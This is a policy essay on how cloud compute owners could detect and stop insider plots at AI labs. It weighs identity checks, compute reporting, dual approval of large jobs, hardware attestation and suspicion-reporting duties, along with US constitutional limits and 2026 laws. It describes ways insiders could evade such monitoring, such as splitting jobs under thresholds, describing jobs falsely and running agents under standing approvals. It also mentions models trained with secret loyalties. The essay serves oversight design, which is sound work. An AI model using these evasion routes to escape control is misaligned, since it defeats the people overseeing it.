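A compute owner can stop a plot only if it sees the activity, recognises it as misuse, wants to act, acts in time and is independent of the plotters. Each of the main proposals would improve some of these conditions and leave others weak. The most promising is to require labs to get outside approval for large internal jobs, because the owner would then only have to check whether a job was on the approved list. As of the end of 2026, the main AI laws place their duties on developers, not on the companies that rent them computers.

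| Proposal | What it would improve | What it would leave weak |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on customers | The owner's contact with the lab's directors | Recognising misuse by a known lab |
| Reports of total compute to an outside body | Seeing work spread over several owners | Small projects, and speed |
| Approval of large jobs by two independent parties | Recognition, speed and independence | Small jobs and false descriptions |
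| Signed proof from the hardware | Seeing selected facts without exposing secrets | Judging a job's purpose |
| A duty to report suspicions, with legal protection | The owner's willingness to act | Noticing anything to report |

### Identity checks on customers everyone knows

Banks have to verify who their customers are, monitor their accounts and report suspicious activity to the government. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out large amounts of compute.

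Under their scheme, a provider would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of a threshold. They suggested an initial threshold of roughly the computing used to train models such as GPT-4. Before a customer crossed the threshold, the provider would verify the company and its owners, managers and directors, and ask what the computing was for. It would then watch for use that didn't fit the answer, such as training by a customer that had said it was only running a finished model.

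This would do little about insiders at a lab that its suppliers already know. A chief executive planning a coup would pass an identity check and could truthfully describe almost any job as "developing AI models". The proposal also left inference out, so it wouldn't cover insiders who ran 10,000 copies of a finished model. The list of directors could still be useful, because an owner that had already verified the directors' identities could contact them without going through the chief executive.

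The US government began to write such rules but never aimed the identity checks at American labs. In January 2021, Donald Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as a defence against foreign hackers. Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added a requirement to report foreigners who trained large models, and in January 2024 the department proposed a rule covering both. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), the duties would have ended once a provider established that a customer and its main owners were "U.S. persons". That term included anyone located in the United States, so even a foreign citizen running a lab from San Francisco would have counted.

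A second proposal would have covered American labs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a proposal to require reports on development work, cybersecurity and tests for dangerous capabilities. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), companies would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months. The rule would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at top speed. The retraining job in the earlier example was more than 400 times too small to fall under the rule.

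Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and neither rule is known to have taken effect. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, still listed the identity rule as a proposal that March.

American policy on rented compute has since concentrated on China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to let the Commerce Department control foreign access to American chips through the cloud, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). On 16 November the department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers that rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Cloud companies may hire staff and buy software to comply, and could later use both for other checks, but Amazon learns nothing about what Anthropic's executives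 are doing by confirming that a customer isn't Chinese.

### A total from the suppliers

A law could require every supplier to report a lab's chip-hours to an outside body, so that comparing them with the lab's own records wouldn't depend on the lab's permission. Ansari found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on developers' self-reported figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

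Such a comparison would work much better for large projects than for small ones. In the earlier example, a secret research programme on 10,000 accelerators left a gap of 2%. Running 10,000 copies of a model on 500 accelerators would leave a gap of only 0.1%. To detect it, the lab's records would have to account for idle machines and failed jobs to within 0.1%.

Reports also arrive late. If insiders retrained a model in the first week of January, a quarterly report would cover the job about twelve weeks after it ended. Weekly reports would arrive sooner, but the insiders would already have the model.

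A lab that runs its own site gets no invoice for chip-hours. A bill in Congress would require every AI data center above 50 megawatts to report its environmental impact each year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). If those reports included electricity use, they would help an outside body estimate how much computing power such a lab had, though they wouldn't show what the lab used it for.

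Owners could also share information with each other. Egan and Heim note that US competition authorities have already said that well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They want similar guidance for compute. Such guidance could more easily cover the sharing of warnings about hacking from a lab's account than the sharing of sales figures.

### Two signatures before a large job starts

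Forethought suggests having more people sign off on large computing projects, but this would restrain a chief executive only if at least one of those people didn't work for him.

1. A researcher registers a job's size, purpose, code and data.
2. A manager at the lab approves it with a digital signature.
3. An outside auditor whom only the board can dismiss adds a second signature.
4. The lab's software records the approval in a log and sends a copy outside the company. Each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so anybody who altered an old entry would make the later fingerprints wrong.
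5. The compute owner receives the approved sizes and dates, but not the purposes, and compares them with the groups of machines it sees working together.

This would make the owner's task much easier, because the owner would only need to check whether a job had approval, not tell illicit jobs from innocent ones that look the same. An unlisted job on 1,000 accelerators would break the rules whatever its purpose, and because approval must come before a job starts, the owner could question the job on its first day.

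The reviewing would be affordable. The example fleet has room for at most 500 week-long jobs of that size each week, which would occupy six or seven full-time reviewers at half an hour per job. But half an hour isn't long enough to search training data for signs of a secret loyalty, so the reviewers would often have to trust the description.

Insiders could also keep their jobs below the size limit. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000, customers began to split their deposits, and Congress later made this a crime. A lab could guard against splitting by counting together all the jobs that one person runs or that change the same model. Inference is a harder problem because a lab would probably give its platform for internal agents one standing approval, and insiders could run their 10,000 copies under it. The auditor would have to check who was giving the agents their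 tasks.

### What the chips could prove

Insiders might register one job and run another. Confidential-computing hardware could reveal this by signing a fingerprint of the software and data it had loaded. The auditor would compare that fingerprint with the approved version's. But a match can't show that the auditor was right to approve the job.

Future chips could also limit how much computing a lab does. Ansari describes a design that scatters 10,000 small security blocks across a chip. Together they would take up less than 1% of an H100. The blocks would subtract each calculation from an allowance, and the chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. Whoever issued the licences could therefore stop a lab's machines without entering the building, even at a site the lab owned.

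Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, which would then take another 4 years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, they would be widespread some time between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari also argues that designers should aim for hardware that shows signs of tampering, since nobody can make hardware unbreakable.

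### A duty to report suspicions

US banks that report suspicious activity are legally protected if the customer sues, and they are not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Similar rules for compute owners would remove two reasons to stay silent. Amazon wouldn't have to worry that its contract with a lab forbade the report, and the authorities could investigate without the lab's leaders hearing about it.

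Reporting is also much cheaper than cutting off a lab, so an owner would need less evidence. Suppose a mistaken report would cost the owner $5 million in legal fees and lost goodwill, and failing to report a real plot would bring a $1 billion penalty. Under the earlier rule for when to act, the owner should report anything with more than a 0.5% chance of being real. An alert with a 0.9% chance would qualify, so the owner would send about a hundred reports a year about one lab, nearly all false. An agency could handle that number, but it would need evidence from inside the lab to settle each case.

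Banking also shows that a duty to report achieves little without penalties. American regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied, according to Egan and Heim. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reports rose sharply, and customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim also suggest rewarding employees who report violations. A reward could help if the owner's executives had joined a plot, since it would give an engineer a reason to go to the authorities without them.

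### Would the US Constitution allow it?

American courts haven't ruled on compute monitoring. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law journal article, applies decisions about phones, email and cloud storage to it. The article concludes that the government could probably require owners to report how much computing a customer used, but would have much more trouble requiring them to find out why.

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and a company can count as the government's agent if the law makes it search. A federal appeals court decided that Google was not an agent when it scanned files for images of child abuse, because the law required it to report such images but not to look for them. Lu argues that, by the same reasoning, a duty to report known misuse of compute would not make Amazon an agent, but a duty to inspect training data might.

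Bills and usage logs probably have little legal protection, because customers give cloud companies that information in the ordinary course of business. Encrypted data has more protection. Courts disagree about whether officials can open the underlying files without a warrant when software has flagged a job but no employee has examined it.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts generally allow the government to demand factual, uncontroversial information if supplying it isn't too burdensome. A requirement to report chip-hours would probably pass this test, but requiring owners to give an opinion on whether a customer's model could be used for harm might face stricter review. Lu thinks that forcing owners to build a way around their own encryption would probably be unconstitutional. The FBI's dispute with Apple over a locked iPhone in 2016 raised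 the same question, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts settled it.

The legally safest duty therefore has a serious weakness, because an owner that has to report only what it already knows can avoid reporting by not looking.

Getting a lab's consent in advance to share its usage figures could solve part of the problem. Lu reports that courts disagree about whether accepting a company's terms counts as consent to a search, partly because many people never read them. A frontier lab has lawyers negotiate its contracts, so it could hardly claim that it hadn't understood a clear clause.

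### Costs, secrets and a government that wants power

American financial firms spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a scheme for compute to cost far less, since only a few companies rent out machines on this scale and only a few customers need them. The risk to trade secrets is a stronger objection than cost. A rival could learn a lot from a list of a lab's projects, so the auditor should keep each project's purpose confidential and tell the owner of the machines only its size and dates. This would also give an ambitious owner less information to use against a competitor.

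The government that received the reports could misuse them too. A president planning a coup could use the reports to decide which lab to pressure, and could use emergency powers to shut down a lab that might resist him.

Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Trump lobbied Nvidia's directors to reinstate its chief executive, who had resigned, and that they did. The episode didn't involve compute monitoring, but it shows how directly a president can try to influence a company that the labs depend on. A safer law would send the reports to more than one body and require a judge's approval for any shutdown lasting more than a few days.

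### What labs have to do now

The EU AI Act requires companies whose models exceed its compute threshold to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. But the law defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and property damage, so a quiet political takeover might not qualify. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers large developers, takes effect in January 2027.

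None of these three laws requires compute owners to monitor their customers or report on them. Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits, which could involve the owners if auditors had a right to get invoices directly from a lab's suppliers.

Other arrangements are voluntary. In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the Commerce Department early access to unreleased models, as OpenAI and Anthropic had done since 2024 (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). PYMNTS reported that an executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for such access. Testing these models could show officials how capable they are, but only if the labs submit them. In September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

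Congress may go further. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require independent audits and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require the companies it covers to be able to shut down their AI systems. If a lab's leaders ignored an order under either law, the government would probably turn to whoever could disconnect the machines. It is uncertain whether either bill will become law, because Democrats will control both houses from January 2027 while Trump remains president.

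### Evaluators inside the lab

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the scheduler's records, the training data and the instructions given to agents. She could also ask a research team whether it knew about a large job run under its name. A compute owner can do none of this, so evaluators have a much better chance of recognising a plot.

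Evaluators have less power than a compute owner to stop a power grab. The lab's leaders decide which systems evaluators can enter, and can ask them to leave. OpenAI, for example, could remove non-public information from the outside investigators' report on the Hugging Face attack. A lab can't dismiss its compute owner so easily, because it would lose the machines.

Under a contract, the lab's board could authorise the evaluators to alert the compute owner if they found signs of a secret project. The owner would immediately preserve its records, and would disconnect particular machines if a judge or an agreed group of directors confirmed a request to do so. The evaluators would also notify the owner and the board whenever the lab restricted their access, so a chief executive couldn't remove them secretly. Many restrictions would have innocent causes, such as a dispute over a confidential product,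 so a notice alone shouldn't trigger a shutdown.
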